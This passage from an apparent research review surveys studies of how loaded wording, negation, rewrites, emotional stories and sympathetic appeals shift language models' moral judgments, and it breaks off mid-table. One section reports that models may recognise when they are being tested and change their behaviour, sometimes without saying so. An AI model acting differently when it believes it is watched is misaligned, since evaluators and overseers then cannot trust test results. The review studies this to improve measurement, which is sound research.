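The same arithmetic works for the brake manager. Suppose a model says "yes" 70% of the time when asked whether the manager acted wrongly, and "no" 50% of the time when asked whether the manager acted properly. Both answers condemn the manager. A pull towards "yes" raises the first figure and lowers the second, so their average, 60%, estimates the model's actual stance, and the 20-point gap between them measures the pull. To find out whether the word or its position causes the gap, the researcher repeats both questions with "no or yes" in place of "yes or no". The pull stays the same if it is towards the word "yes" and reverses if it is towards the first option.

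Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest gap in Huang's experiment when it answered without reasoning first. The gap was −0.91 on a scale from −1 to 1, with −0.70 due to a bias towards the word "no" and −0.21 to a bias towards the second option. Someone who asked the model only whether it approved would have concluded that it strongly rejected such actions. With reasoning switched on, the gap shrank by 0.70.

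Huang also replaced "yes" and "no" with letters and varied which letter meant which. This showed that some models prefer to give an affirmative verdict, whatever word or letter expresses it. The preference was largest in OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna without reasoning, at +0.42, although the model's ordinary gap was only −0.08. However, when Huang reversed the question by exchanging the whole question instead of just the verb, the preference fell to between +0.07 and +0.13, which is not distinguishable from zero.

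Paired prompts are less exposed to these problems than single questions, because both versions end with the same question. If a pull towards "yes" adds 0.5 to the log-odds in both versions, it cancels out of the wording shift, but it still affects the count of flips because it changes which cases lie close to the dividing line. If the question says "cover-up" in only one version, the pull is hard to separate from the effect of the loaded word. Using the same neutral question in both versions avoids this.

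Cases near the dividing line are also useful because they can show whether wording sways a model. In Huang's experiment, how the question was asked mattered most on dilemmas where the model was undecided and hardly at all where it was sure. GPT-5.4-mini without reasoning was close to undecided on 17 of the 18 dilemmas, so its small gap showed real resistance. Gemini 3 Flash was close to undecided on only three, and Huang's analysis suggests that its small gap hid two large pulls in opposite directions. Similarly, a set of blatant frauds and obvious accidents would make any model look immune to loaded wording. Researchers therefore need accounts that the model rates near the middle when they are worded neutrally.

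A model can also answer without fixed options. Huang asked models to state their decision in their own words, and two judge models then recorded which course of action each response chose. The models committed to a course in 97.5% of 23,035 responses. Where both judges scored a response, they agreed 99.3% of the time and never recorded opposite choices. In a study of loaded wording, the judge should see only the response, because the wording of the account could influence the judge too.

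### "Should" and "should not"

Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Syntactic Framing Fragility*, tested whether models give consistent answers when a proposal contains a negation. They put 14 ethical scenarios to 23 models. In one scenario, a repairman cannot afford surgery that may prevent a daughter's permanent disability, and knows of a business that would be easy to break into. The model had to agree or disagree with one of four proposals:

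- "They should rob the store to pay for the surgery."
- "They should not rob the store to pay for the surgery."
- "They should save their daughter even if it means they must rob the store."
- "They should not save their daughter if it means they must rob the store."

Elkins and Chun counted agreement with the first or third proposal, or disagreement with the second or fourth, as endorsing the robbery. They asked for 30 answers to each proposal and calculated how often the model endorsed the robbery. Their Syntactic Variation Index is the highest of the four endorsement rates minus the lowest. It averaged 0.52, where 0 is perfect consistency and 1 is a complete reversal.

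Small open-source models were the least consistent. They endorsed the act in 29% of answers to "should" proposals and 80% of answers to simple "should not" proposals. The figures were 25% and 40% for the US commercial models, and 31% and 27% for the Chinese ones. Elkins and Chun suggest that weaker models react to a phrase such as "rob the store" and fail to process the "not".

Huang's work suggests that the small models may instead be biased towards the word "disagree". By the same figures, they disagreed with 71% of the "should" proposals and 80% of the "should not" proposals. Such a bias could also explain this pattern, but the audit did not test for it.

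The scoring also treats some coherent views as contradictions. Someone who thinks the robbery would be excusable but not a duty would disagree that the repairman should rob the store and also disagree that he should not. The scoring counts the first answer as rejecting the act and the second as endorsing it. Elkins and Chun acknowledge the related problem that "should not" suggests somebody was considering the act and may prompt different reasoning.

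The index also doesn't correct for sampling noise. A model with a 50% probability of endorsing an act under all four proposals would still have an average index of about 0.19, because four samples of 30 answers rarely agree exactly. Elkins and Chun call anything below 0.2 robust. Chance therefore accounts for some of the average of 0.52, but far from all of it.

The audit points to a problem with the brake manager example, where "did not disclose" contains a negation, unlike "covered up". If a model handles "not" badly, part of the difference between its estimates for the two versions could come from grammar rather than from the blame the wording implies. Using "left out" in the neutral version avoids this problem.

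### When a rewrite changes too much

If only one phrase is swapped, the two prompts in a pair differ only in that phrase, but real accusers write whole letters in an angry tone. Researchers who want realistic material often have a model rewrite entire texts, and the model changes more than the tone.

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *RATE* using reward models, which score texts and help to train other models. They added typing errors to film reviews, but only to those that began with a vowel. The first letter of a review should not affect its score. They then had GPT-4o rewrite the reviews so that those beginning with a vowel no longer did, and vice versa. GPT-4o also corrected the typing errors without being asked. One review with errors scored −7.6 before the rewrite and −5.6 after it. Someone comparing only these scores would wrongly conclude that beginning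 with a vowel lowers a review's score by 2 points.

Reber and colleagues solved this by rewriting the text a second time, back to a vowel. The second rewrite also scored −5.6, so the difference between the two rewrites is zero, which is correct because rewriting fixed the errors in both. A researcher with a real complaint that says "covered up" could have a model rewrite it in neutral words, then rewrite the result in loaded words, and compare the two rewrites.

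The method works if the rewriting model makes the same unwanted changes in both directions. That is plausible for typing errors but less so for accusations, because a model may invent a motive when it makes a text harsher and is less likely to do so when it makes one milder. The blind check of the facts is therefore still necessary.

Length and clarity can also differ between versions. Lukassen and colleagues found a large effect using emotional rewrites by GPT-4-Turbo, but could not tell how much of it was due to tone, because emotional text may also be less clear. They suggest rewrites that keep clarity constant. Using two rewriting models, as Priest did, also helps, because a shift that appears with only one model's rewrites probably comes from how that model rewrites text.

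### When the model knows the test

Models learn from text that includes famous experiments and public test questions, so a model may repeat a known result or recognise what a researcher is looking for. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) examined this with classic psychology experiments. Its prompts either named the experiment or presented it as a routine task, and used either the textbook materials or invented ones with the same structure.

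One was Solomon Asch's study of conformity, in which people compare the lengths of lines after hearing several others give the same wrong answer. About a third of human participants go along with the group. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B never did so when the prompt didn't name the experiment. When the prompt called the task a replication of Asch's experiment, the model conformed in 83.3% of trials. In some of these answers, it stated the correct line and then chose the group's line. Two Llama models from Meta hardly ever conformed in either condition.

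A test of framing, with outcomes worded as gains or losses, gave a similar result. The wording changed gpt-oss-120B's rate of choosing the safe option by 2 percentage points without the name and 62 points with it. The effect rose to 79 points with an invented scenario, so memorized textbook figures don't fully explain it. But Bose used only one scenario of each type and tested framing on a single model.

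Memory of the materials had a clearer effect when the prompt named the experiment and also told the model to value group harmony. In that condition, Llama 3.3 70B conformed in 46.2% of trials with Asch's lines and 3.8% of trials with invented symbols in their place. This is a good reason to write new accounts of misconduct for a study instead of using well-known ones.

Bose told the models which experiment they were in, so the results do not show that models recognize an experiment without being told. Naming the experiment may also have acted as an instruction to conform. Even so, a researcher who writes "this is a study of framing effects" in a prompt could create the effect the study is meant to measure.

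Refusals can also distort a comparison. In a task about dividing points between members of two groups, gpt-oss-120B refused 14.4% of the time without the name and 23.8% with it, so the two averages come from different selections of answers. If a model declines to speculate about a "cover-up" more often than about a missing test result, the remaining answers to the "cover-up" version may be unusually confident. The number of refusals for each version should be reported alongside the wording shift.

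Studies have found mixed evidence on whether models behave differently when they notice they are being tested. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites findings that models can often tell they are being tested, and that reasoning models' behaviour changes little when they mention it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites an experiment in which strengthening or weakening models' awareness of being tested changed their safety-related behaviour, though the size and direction of the change varied between models. A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it, so searching its answers for remarks about testing can miss this awareness.

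If a model recognises the test, it might correct for the loaded word, and paired prompts would then understate the wording shift in ordinary use. It might instead reproduce a bias described in its training data, and the prompts would then overstate the shift. Researchers can make recognition less likely by placing the account among emails and complaints like those a model would process in ordinary use, and by asking for a routine assessment of the whole file.

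## Describing the same act in harsher or softer words

To test loaded verbs directly, researchers could tell a model that the brake manager either "left out" or "covered up" the failed test, and ask each time for the probability of misconduct. Nobody seems to have published such a test. In existing experiments, researchers change how a text describes an act, then ask the model how wrong the act was, whether it was justified, whether a duty applied, or a question less related to wrongdoing. In most of these experiments, the text also states plainly that the act took place, which leaves the model little to estimate.

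*Same Facts, Different Updates* (Gibson, Crosse and colleagues, 2026) tests how morally charged wording affects probabilities, but in a medical decision rather than a judgment of wrongdoing. Four models read about two patients competing for treatment. Person A had an 85% chance of success and Person B a slightly lower one. The models gave each patient a probability expressing how strongly they recommended that patient, then answered again after reading one more sentence about the patients' backgrounds. Some prompts used a neutral phrase such as "lower-income background", and others a morally charged one such as "disadvantaged background". Because the probabilities express recommendations, no fact could show that they were too high or too low. The two phrases also differ in content, since a person can be disadvantaged without being poor.

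The experiment can still help anyone running the missing test, because it shows that the set-up matters. Gibson and colleagues compared models that could see their own first answer with models that received the second question in a new conversation. Using only neutral phrases, they made 32 comparisons, one for each combination of model and type of background. In 16 of them, the added sentence had a significantly different effect in the two set-ups. Seeing the first answer moved the model further towards Person B in 11 of these and less far in the other five. This is a further reason to test "left out" and "covered up" in separate conversations.

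### Six ways to soften a harmful act

A small public dataset from 2026 offers the most direct evidence on softer wording. It covers 81 harmful business practices, including cruelty to animals, abuse of workers, pollution and fraud. Gemma-2-9b, an open model Google released in 2024, scored how wrong each practice was when described plainly and in six rewrites. The rewrites use categories from the linguist Theo van Leeuwen, who studied how texts represent people and justify what they do. The table illustrates each kind of rewrite with a simplified sentence about a dairy farm, one of the businesses in the dataset.

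| Rewrite | What it does | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| None | | "The farm takes newborn calves from their mothers." |
| Euphemism | Uses softer words | "The farm moves newborn calves to independent care." |
| Agent deletion | Leaves out who acted | "Newborn calves are taken from their mothers." |
| Nominalization | Turns the verb into a noun | "Separation of newborn calves from their mothers takes place." |
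| Functionalization | Names people or animals by their use | "The farm takes new stock from its milk producers." |
| Necessity | Presents the act as unavoidable | "The farm has to take newborn calves from their mothers." |
| Aggregation | Turns individuals into a quantity | "The farm carries out 400 separations a year." |

Euphemism lowered the model's scores more than any other rewrite. It also changed some of the model's verdicts when it had to answer yes or no to whether the act was wrong. The dataset's summary reports 38% for this test without defining the figure. Most likely, the model called the plain version wrong and the euphemistic version not wrong in 38% of cases. If the test included all 81 acts, that would be about 31 changed verdicts, and the 95% interval for the share would be roughly 28% to 49%. The figure does not mean that euphemism lowered a probability of misconduct by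 38%.

The data include only one score for each version, so they can't be used to measure how much scores vary by chance. But chance probably explains few of the flips, because the plain versions describe acts that a model should almost always call wrong, such as selling glass beads as diamonds.

A further test on 78 acts used every combination of three of the rewrites. Combined rewrites lowered scores little more than the strongest one did alone. For example, if euphemism alone lowered a score by 2 points and agent deletion alone lowered it by 1, the two together would lower it by little more than 2. One possible reason is that a vague phrase already hides most of what makes an act look bad, leaving little for the other rewrites to hide.

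Many of the rewrites also change the facts. In one plain version, an estate agent knowingly sells a house on unstable landfill without disclosing the risk. The version that omits the estate agent still mentions the missing disclosure but drops "knowingly", which distinguishes fraud from an oversight. In another plain version, a chemical plant dumps cyanide in a creek to avoid treatment fees, and the rewrite omits this motive. Some rewrites add facts instead. The functionalized sentence about a coal plant releasing radioactive ash into lakes adds that the ash compromises the regional water supply.

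The six kinds of rewrite also overlap. In one original description, a garment factory "locks its doors" to keep workers in. In the version meant only to remove the agent, exit is "restricted" during operating hours, which could describe an ordinary badge reader. The rewrite drops the mention of the factory but also softens the verb, so the effect of the grammar alone is probably smaller than the scores suggest. The dataset is good evidence that softer descriptions lower this model's judgments, but weaker evidence that they do so when every fact stays the same, and it has only one judge.

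An older study, *CATs are Fuzzy PETs* (2022), replaced euphemisms with their literal meanings, which makes a text harsher. A classifier trained on Twitter posts then gave the sentences noticeably higher scores for negativity and offensiveness. But the classifier's task was to score the text, which really had become blunter, while Gemma-2-9b's was to judge the act.

### Words that suggest a duty

Leaving a test out of a report is misconduct only if the manager had a duty to include it, so words that suggest a duty could also change an estimate of wrongdoing. Park, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Deontological Keyword Bias*, tested whether "must", "ought to", "should" and "have to" lead models to identify duties where there are none. They added these words to sentences and asked models whether each sentence was deontic, meaning about what someone is obliged or allowed to do. They used 445 sentences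 that describe duties, such as a father keeping a school's emergency contacts up to date, and 445 everyday sentences that do not.

The added word largely determined whether the models classified a sentence as deontic. OpenAI's GPT-4o classified 2% of the everyday sentences as deontic without such a word and 98% with one. Llama-3.1-8B showed the smallest change of the six models compared, from 0% to 54%. On average, the models classified 86% of the everyday sentences as deontic with "must" and 64% with "have to", with the other two words in between. Negated forms such as "must not" had much the same effect, which is reasonable because a prohibition is also a kind of duty.

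People react to these words too, so Park and colleagues distinguish a keyword effect, which is any rise in judged obligation, from a keyword bias, which is a rise where people see no obligation. On a scale from 0 to 5, people's average rating of the everyday sentences rose from 1.90 to 3.33 when the word was present. GPT-4o's rose from 0.10 to 4.90, more than three times as much.

GPT-4o also made the opposite mistake. When sentences describing duties lacked a word such as "must", it gave them an average of 0.30, compared with 3.11 from people. A model like this may therefore overlook a duty stated without "must" or mistake advice containing "should" for a duty.

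The wording of the question explains part of this. A linguist could reasonably call almost any sentence with "must" deontic because of its grammar, whether or not the duty is genuine. When Park and colleagues asked instead whether a sentence "mandates compliance in all cases", GPT-4o and two smaller models gave almost no positive answers for the everyday sentences, with or without the added word. The added word still changed other models' answers, and it changed every model's scores when they rated sentences from 0 to 100. Park and colleagues treat this score as the probability that a sentence states an obligation, which is different from the probability that someone broke one.

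The effect largely disappeared when the models had to apply a duty to a situation. Park and colleagues wrote 110 short cases in which someone has a duty but cannot fulfil it, and asked the models whether the person still had to comply. Adding "must" to the description of the duty made only a small difference, in no consistent direction. In the brake manager's case, this suggests that a model could mistake a policy saying engineers "should" send test results to the regulator for a strict rule. The word might matter less if the account also explained that the manager was in hospital when the report was due.

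### Pronouns and the passive voice

Some changes of wording involve no moral language. Fernandes, Santos and Vaz-de-Melo (2026), in *Widespread Gender and Pronoun Bias in Moral Judgments Across LLMs*, started with 550 sentences such as "I deserve a raise from my company because I work hard". They changed the pronoun, the number of people or the stated gender to produce 27 versions of each sentence, and asked nine models to label every version fair or unfair. The correct label was "fair" for half of the original sentences and "unfair" for the other half.

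Models were generally most likely to call a claim fair when it was written in the third person, and least likely when it was written in the second. For Grok 4 Fast, a model from xAI, changing "I" to the third person raised the share of "fair" labels by 5.3 percentage points, and changing it to "you" lowered the share by 7.0. The gap between the second and third person was much larger in Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta, at 36 points.

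These shifts can be hard to see in a model's overall accuracy. Grok called more claims fair in the third person than in the first, but its accuracy was nearly the same (76.8% and 77.1%, respectively) because the additional "fair" labels were correct about as often as they were wrong.

Stating a gender, for example by adding "as a man", often had a larger effect than changing the pronoun. Seven of the eight models other than Grok gave the "fair" label to men 10 to 30 points less often than to non-binary people. This is better described as bias about people than as an effect of loaded wording, because the phrase adds a fact about the person, even if that fact is irrelevant to the claim. Fernandes and colleagues tested claims about what someone deserves, so their results don't show whether a model would judge "You left the test out" more harshly than "The manager left the test out".

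The passive voice can hide who did something, and agent deletion in the business dataset relied on it. It made little difference in *Contextual StereoSet* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026), which asked four models to predict what most people would do after seeing a car break-in in an unfamiliar neighbourhood. The options were walking to a police station, asking a relative for a lift or knocking on a neighbour's door. The models chose the police in 76.8% of responses when the sentence about the break-in was active, 80.6% when it was passive but still mentioned the offender, 75.8% when it was passive and left the offender out, and 77.5% when it used a passive with "getting", as in "a car getting broken into".

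Basu and Chakraborty take the 4.8-point difference between the highest and lowest figures as a sign that mentioning the offender makes a crime seem more serious. But the active sentence also mentions the offender, and its figure is only 1 point above the lowest. The difference could also be due to chance. Their similar test about hiring collected 352 responses for each form of the sentence, and with that many responses, chance differences of up to about 6 points would not be unusual. The effect was larger in GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, which chose the police 13.2 points less often when the sentence was passive.

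The question is about what a witness would do, so the answers do not measure how guilty the offender seems. The standard prompt also mentions the perpetrator running away, so it is clear that somebody broke into the car even if the previous sentence doesn't mention them. An account of workplace misconduct may have no such clue. "The failed test was left out of the report" leaves open whether the manager, an assistant or a software error was responsible, so a model should give a lower probability that the manager did it.

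### Which changes have the largest effects

The percentages in these studies are not directly comparable because the models, cases and questions differ, so it is safer to compare changes within one study. For *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) took 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Repeating the same prompt flipped between 4% and 13% of the models' verdicts. Small edits to the words and structure flipped 7.5%, so they had little or no effect beyond that variation. Rewriting the story from another point of view flipped 24.3%, about 11 to 20 points more than repeating the prompt did.

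Changing an account from "I" to "she" can also remove the narrator's attitude to the events. It makes a self-interested account seem to come from an outsider, whom a reader has some reason to trust more. The claims in Fernandes and colleagues' experiment were single sentences, which left much less room for these changes. That may be why most of Grok's pronoun effects were smaller.

In most of the other results too, models tended to respond most to wording that can also carry information, like the thick verbs and added facts discussed earlier. Small edits and the passive voice had little effect when they didn't change what a reader would think happened. Euphemisms, which can make it unclear what happened, and "must", which can turn advice into a rule, both had large effects. Such effects are therefore harder to dismiss as simple errors, although GPT-4o reacted to "must" far more strongly than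 people did.

### Harsher words against softer ones

The business dataset has only softer versions, so it cannot show whether harsher words raise judgments by as much as softer words lower them. In *Decoded but Unused* (2026), Konrad, Tanyel and Ayvaz tested both harsher and softer wording, using 100 events from *Attack on Titan*, a Japanese comic and television series, and *Game of Thrones*. Each event had a version sympathetic to the person who acted, a version condemning that person, and an abstract version in the third person. They asked Gemma-3-4B, another open model from Google, whether the actions were justified.

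The score for each answer is the model's raw score for "Yes" minus its raw score for "No". This equals the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two words' probabilities, so it is on the same log-odds scale as the wording shift defined earlier. A higher score means the model is more likely to call the act justified. The average was about +0.1 for the sympathetic versions, −8 for the abstract ones and −12 for the condemning ones. Compared with the abstract wording, sympathetic wording therefore raised the score by about 8 and condemning wording lowered it by about 4.

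For a single event with exactly these scores, the probability of "Yes" would be 52% in the sympathetic version, 0.03% in the abstract one and 0.0006% in the condemning one. The condemning version would therefore make "Yes" about 50 times less likely than the abstract one. A researcher who counted only verdicts would miss this effect, because the answer would be "No" in both versions, and would see only the sympathetic version change the answer.

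The larger shift may come more from the reasons and point of view in the sympathetic versions than from their emotive words. In one sympathetic version, a character who is about to use a weapon of mass destruction explains that every nation has agreed to exterminate the character's people and that there was no other way. If these claims are true, a careful judge should consider them when deciding whether the act is justified. Konrad and colleagues also wrote versions of ten events that matched in length, style and emotional vocabulary. The shift between the condemning and sympathetic versions was still 10.8, compared with 12.2 for the full set. This supports the explanation, though ten events are too few to be sure.

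The model may also have known the stories, which could explain part of the shift. When Konrad and colleagues replaced the names in 40 of the *Attack on Titan* events with general labels, such as "Homeland H" for a country, the shift fell from 9.0 to 6.2, so most of it remained.

For 17 of the 100 events, the model was less willing to call the act justified after reading the sympathetic version than after reading the condemning one. Konrad and colleagues classified the narrators without looking at the model's answers, and found that in 15 of these 17 cases a wrongdoer, such as an abusive parent or a war criminal, was defending the act in the first person. With those cases removed, the sympathetic version had the expected effect in 98% of the remaining events.

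All ten models that had been trained to follow instructions became more favourable on average when the account was sympathetic, but the shift ranged from 3.6 in Llama-3.1-8B to 17.8 in Qwen-2.5-32B. The shift grew with model size among the Qwen models but shrank with it among the Gemma-2 models. Gemma-2-9b, the only judge in the business dataset, had the third-smallest shift at 7.3, so other models might react more strongly to euphemism than it did. All ten are small by current standards, and the results may not apply to the strongest models of late 2026.

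Even if harsh and soft words had equal effects in log-odds, their effects could look unequal in percentages. Suppose each word moves an estimate by 1 in log-odds. From 20%, the harsh word raises the estimate to 40% and the soft word lowers it to 8%, so the harsh word seems stronger. From 90%, the harsh word raises it to 96% and the soft word lowers it to 77%, so the soft word seems stronger. The plain versions in the business dataset describe acts that nearly everyone would condemn, which leaves little room for harsher words to raise the estimate. The estimate for a vague suspicion about the brake manager starts much lower, so a harsh word could easily change it more than a soft one.

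To compare the effects of harsher and softer wording fairly, researchers need a harsh phrase and a soft phrase whose moral tone is equally far from that of the neutral one. Capraro and Vanzo had separate participants rate the moral tone of each word in their money game. Researchers could use similar ratings to choose matching harsh and soft phrases for "left the failed test out".

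## Emotional stories, appeals and tone

The brake manager's case can contain strong emotion that doesn't come from the words used to describe the omission. The engineer who complains might mention a horrible encounter on the way to work, and the manager might reply with a tearful account of the pressure to launch the brake on time. The encounter adds incidental emotion, which has no bearing on whether the manager hid the test. The tearful account is an emotional appeal, meaning emotional language that a party to the case uses to win sympathy or provoke anger. A good judge can ignore the encounter but has to read the appeal, because people who plead for themselves usually also make claims about what happened.

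Researchers have tested both kinds of emotion on language models, but in the experiments below they collected verdicts, ratings or answers to unrelated questions, not estimates of the probability that misconduct occurred. An experiment with a simulated jury comes closest to measuring an estimate of wrongdoing, because the facts of its cases are in dispute.

### Unrelated stories before a verdict

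The fullest test of incidental emotion is *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, by Andrew Shaw and colleagues. They collected 30 short texts and 30 images that people had already rated for pleasantness, with equal numbers of pleasant, neutral and unpleasant ones. In a pleasant text, you eat breakfast on a free Saturday; in a neutral one, you brush out an elaborate hairdo after a party; and in an unpleasant one, a drunk man who smells of urine grabs your sleeve outside a station. Shaw and colleagues left out extreme events such as a death in the family, which might excuse someone from their usual duties. They put each text before a moral question, joined by the word "Later".

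Shaw and colleagues tested three small open models and OpenAI's larger GPT-4.1. In one set of questions, the models had to call each of 500 everyday situations from the Norm Bank collection good, acceptable or wrong. The researchers calculated the probability of each verdict from the models' token probabilities. The table gives the average probability of "It's wrong".

| Model | No story | Pleasant story | Neutral story | Unpleasant story |
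|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 51% | 34% | 47% | 99.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 44% | 48% | 52% | 75% |
| Qwen3-4B | 56% | 35% | 43% | 81% |
| GPT-4.1 | 55% | 47% | 61% | 87% |

Unpleasant stories raised the probability by 48 points in Gemma-3-4B and by 24 to 32 points in the other models. Compared with the neutral stories, the fairer baseline, the increase was 24 to 53 points. Averaged over the models, each of the ten unpleasant stories raised the probability, so the effect did not come from a single story.

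After an unpleasant story, Gemma-3-4B called almost every situation wrong, and the average probability of "It's good" fell from 28% to 0.1%. Its verdict had almost stopped depending on what the person did, so its 99.7% is not a sign of harsher moral standards. The prompt's layout may have contributed. The story was in the system prompt, where developers normally put a model's standing instructions, and the situation followed in the user's message. A small model could have judged the drunk man's behaviour together with the situation. GPT-4.1 seems less likely to confuse the two texts, so its rise from 61% to 87% is better evidence that the unpleasantness itself mattered.

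Neutral stories also changed GPT-4.1's probability of "It's wrong", by an average of 23 points per situation. Some changes were upward and others downward, so the overall average rose by only 6 points. Unpleasant stories changed the probability by an average of 35 points per situation and raised the overall average by 32, so nearly all the change was towards condemnation.

The effect had no consistent direction in 250 posts from the Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Unpleasant stories lowered Qwen3-4B's probability of blaming only the poster from 55% to 37%, although they had made the same model judge more harshly on Norm Bank. GPT-4.1's rose from 8% to 12%, and the other two models' probabilities changed by about 4 points or less. Only Qwen3-4B's change was statistically significant.

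Shaw and colleagues suggest that emotion has less predictable effects when a case already contains a lot of extraneous detail. The available verdicts could also explain the difference. A Norm Bank situation usually has one person to condemn, so a harsher model can only answer "wrong" more often. A Reddit post describes a quarrel, so a harsher model could blame the poster, the other person or both. The probability of blaming both rose in all four models after unpleasant stories, but by less than 7 points, and no increase was significant compared with no story. The Reddit prompt also asked for a written reason, so it is unclear from the experiment which difference between the two tests mattered.

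A third set of questions, from the MoralChoice benchmark, asked what the model itself would do, for example whether it would help or ignore a hit-and-run victim. When one option was clearly better, as in this example, unpleasant stories cut Llama-3.2-3B's probability of choosing it from 96% to 66%. But neutral stories cut it to 75%, so about two-thirds of the drop came from adding any story at all. For the other models, the probability fell by 3 points or less. In harder dilemmas, stories of every kind shifted the models' choices by 10 to 21 points on average, and unpleasant stories had barely more effect than neutral ones. Unpleasant images had weaker effects than texts, lowering the probability of the better option by less than 3 points in the three models that could read them.

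Shaw and colleagues used the clear dilemmas to look for what makes a model more or less sensitive. These results therefore concern a model's own choices and may not apply to its judgments of other people.

- **Size:** Larger Qwen3 models were steadier. The drop after unpleasant stories shrank from 14 points in the smallest model to 1.4 points in the largest. Gemma broke the pattern, because the 27-billion-parameter version dropped by 11 points and the 4-billion version by only 2.
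- **Training to follow instructions:** Llama-3.2-3B reacted far more after this training than before it, while Gemma-3-4B reacted less.
- **A warning:** Telling the models to ignore morally irrelevant context made almost no difference to GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-4B. The other two models reacted slightly more with the warning than without it.
- **Reasoning:** Qwen3-4B was no steadier when it reasoned before answering, in a smaller test with two stories per dilemma.

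One example of Qwen3-4B's reasoning may help explain why the stories had an effect. It included the possibility that an earlier experience with an untidy roommate might have put the user in a bad mood, followed by an attempt to predict what someone in that mood would do. This is a reasonable way to interpret a story about "you" followed by a question about what "you" would do, but it would not justify judging a stranger more harshly.

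*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) notes that psychologists disagree about how much incidental emotion affects people's moral judgments. It induced disgust in a Qwen3 model by two methods, and both mainly increased the model's condemnation of the acts it read about. The model still condemned acts more strongly when it rated them as more harmful, so disgust seems to have made its judgments harsher without making them independent of the facts, unlike the stories that led Gemma-3-4B to condemn almost everything.

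### Feeling in the user's own question

Emotion has much less effect on questions that have a correct answer. In *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) put sentences such as "I am absolutely furious about this situation!" in front of questions from six standard tests of mathematics, medicine, reading and several kinds of reasoning. Across six emotions and three models, most changes in accuracy were small. DeepSeek-V3.2, for example, solved 95.0% of school mathematics problems without an emotional sentence, 94.8% after an angry one and 95.4% after a sad one.

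On medical questions, accuracy was much the same whether the user was "angry", "very angry" or "extremely angry". Sentences written by four graduate students had about the same effect as sentences written by GPT-4o. Paraphrasing the whole question lowered DeepSeek's score in mathematics by 1.5 to 6.6 points, while an added sentence never changed the score by more than 1 point, wherever it was placed. This is another reason to be careful with experiments that rewrite an entire complaint in an angry tone.

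The exception was a test of social reasoning, with questions about people's motives and reactions in everyday situations. The effects varied most on this test, and the same emotion could raise one model's accuracy and lower another's. Of the six tests, this one is the closest to judging conduct, but accuracy is a poor measure of a shift towards suspicion. If an angry user made a model assume bad intentions more often, the model would do better on questions where the intentions were bad and worse on the others, so its overall score might not change.

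GPT-4 may also be little affected by a user's negative tone, but the evidence is weak. In *ChatGPT Reads Your Tone and Responds Accordingly — Until It Does Not*, Bardol (2025) found that GPT-4 seldom gave negative answers to sceptically worded questions. However, the study mixed tone with opinion, as described earlier, and had the model answer each question only once and then rate its own answer.

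### The feelings of the person who acted

An account can also mention how someone felt about their own conduct. In *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, Saim and Jiang (2026) took 4,678 situations about which people's moral views differ and had GPT-5.1 write one version of each with a pleasant emotion and one with an unpleasant emotion. In one situation, the narrator buys a puppy from a breeder instead of adopting one from a shelter, either "feeling joy" or "feeling remorse". Seven models rated how acceptable each version was, on a scale from 1 to 7.

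Pleasant emotions generally raised the models' ratings of how acceptable an act was, and unpleasant ones lowered them. Qwen-3-8B's ratings changed most, by an average of +1.21 for pleasant emotions and −1.15 for unpleasant ones. Ratings from GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash changed much less, and pleasant emotions slightly lowered Gemini's. The two exceptions among the emotions were remorse, which raised ratings although it is unpleasant, and relief, which lowered them although it is pleasant.

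A second set of claims had clearer answers. These came in groups of four nearly identical claims, two reasonable and two unreasonable. In one group, the speaker expects a boyfriend to pay for dinner, either because it is their anniversary or because the speaker cheated on him. When the same emotion was added to all four claims in a group, the models rated the unreasonable claims higher than the reasonable ones in up to 20% of cases. If the emotion had shifted every rating by the same amount, the order could not have changed, so the models must have combined the emotion with the reasons somehow.

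Saim and Jiang treat these emotions as separate from the act, but some of their sentences connect the two. One template begins "Out of", and an act done "out of anger" has a motive that the original did not mention. Relief at cutting off a teenage daughter's internet access also suggests something about the parent. A reader could therefore have good reason to change a rating. However, people who rated the scenarios did not show the same systematic shifts, which suggests that the models gave too much weight to the added words.

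### A sympathetic defendant

Lawyers often try to win sympathy by describing a client's character. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) tested whether this works on GPT-4o, using an experiment that other researchers had run on 31 US federal judges. The case is an appeal against a war crimes conviction. In one version, the defendant regrets the violence and later helps lead a reconciliation commission. In the other, the defendant mocks the court and shows no remorse. The experiment also varied whether an earlier decision by the same court supported upholding or overturning the conviction.

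When the earlier decision supported the conviction, GPT-4o upheld it in all 25 runs with the sympathetic defendant and in 24 of 25 with the unsympathetic one. The human judges upheld it about 40% of the time for the sympathetic defendant and every time for the unsympathetic one, although only a handful of judges saw each version. Law students behaved much more like GPT-4o than like the judges. Posner and Saran also tested many other models and got largely the same result.

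Sympathy had little chance to affect a model's view of the facts in this case, because both sides had agreed on a statement of facts. The main dispute was the legal question of whether someone who helps an army must have directed that help specifically at its crimes. A model can answer that by following the earlier decision, without considering the defendant. The result is good evidence that a sympathetic defendant doesn't always sway a model, but it is weak evidence about a case like the brake manager's, which depends on what the manager intended.

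### Statements to a simulated jury

In *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, Wu (2026) tested appeals in cases with disputed facts. The benchmark, JuryBench, contains 500 invented criminal cases, which GPT-5.4 wrote and a practising lawyer checked. Each case has two alternative defendants, one who fits a common stereotype and one who does not. Each of 20 models played 12 jurors with different backgrounds and political views, and each juror reached a verdict with and without a statement from the defendant. The full design has 480,000 combinations, and Wu reports 432,000 decisions.

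The jurors had to choose "not guilty" or one crime from a list. The lawyer gave every crime a severity score of up to 15, with 0 for an acquittal, 1 to 5 for minor offences and higher scores for serious ones. Wu then calculated

statement effect = severity without the statement − severity with the statement.

A positive effect means the statement helped the defendant. If a juror would have convicted the defendant of a crime scored 10 but chose one scored 7 after reading the statement, the effect is +3. The table gives the results for eight of the models.

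| Model | Average effect | Milder verdict | Harsher verdict | No change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | +0.55 | 15.0% | 5.3% | 79.7% |
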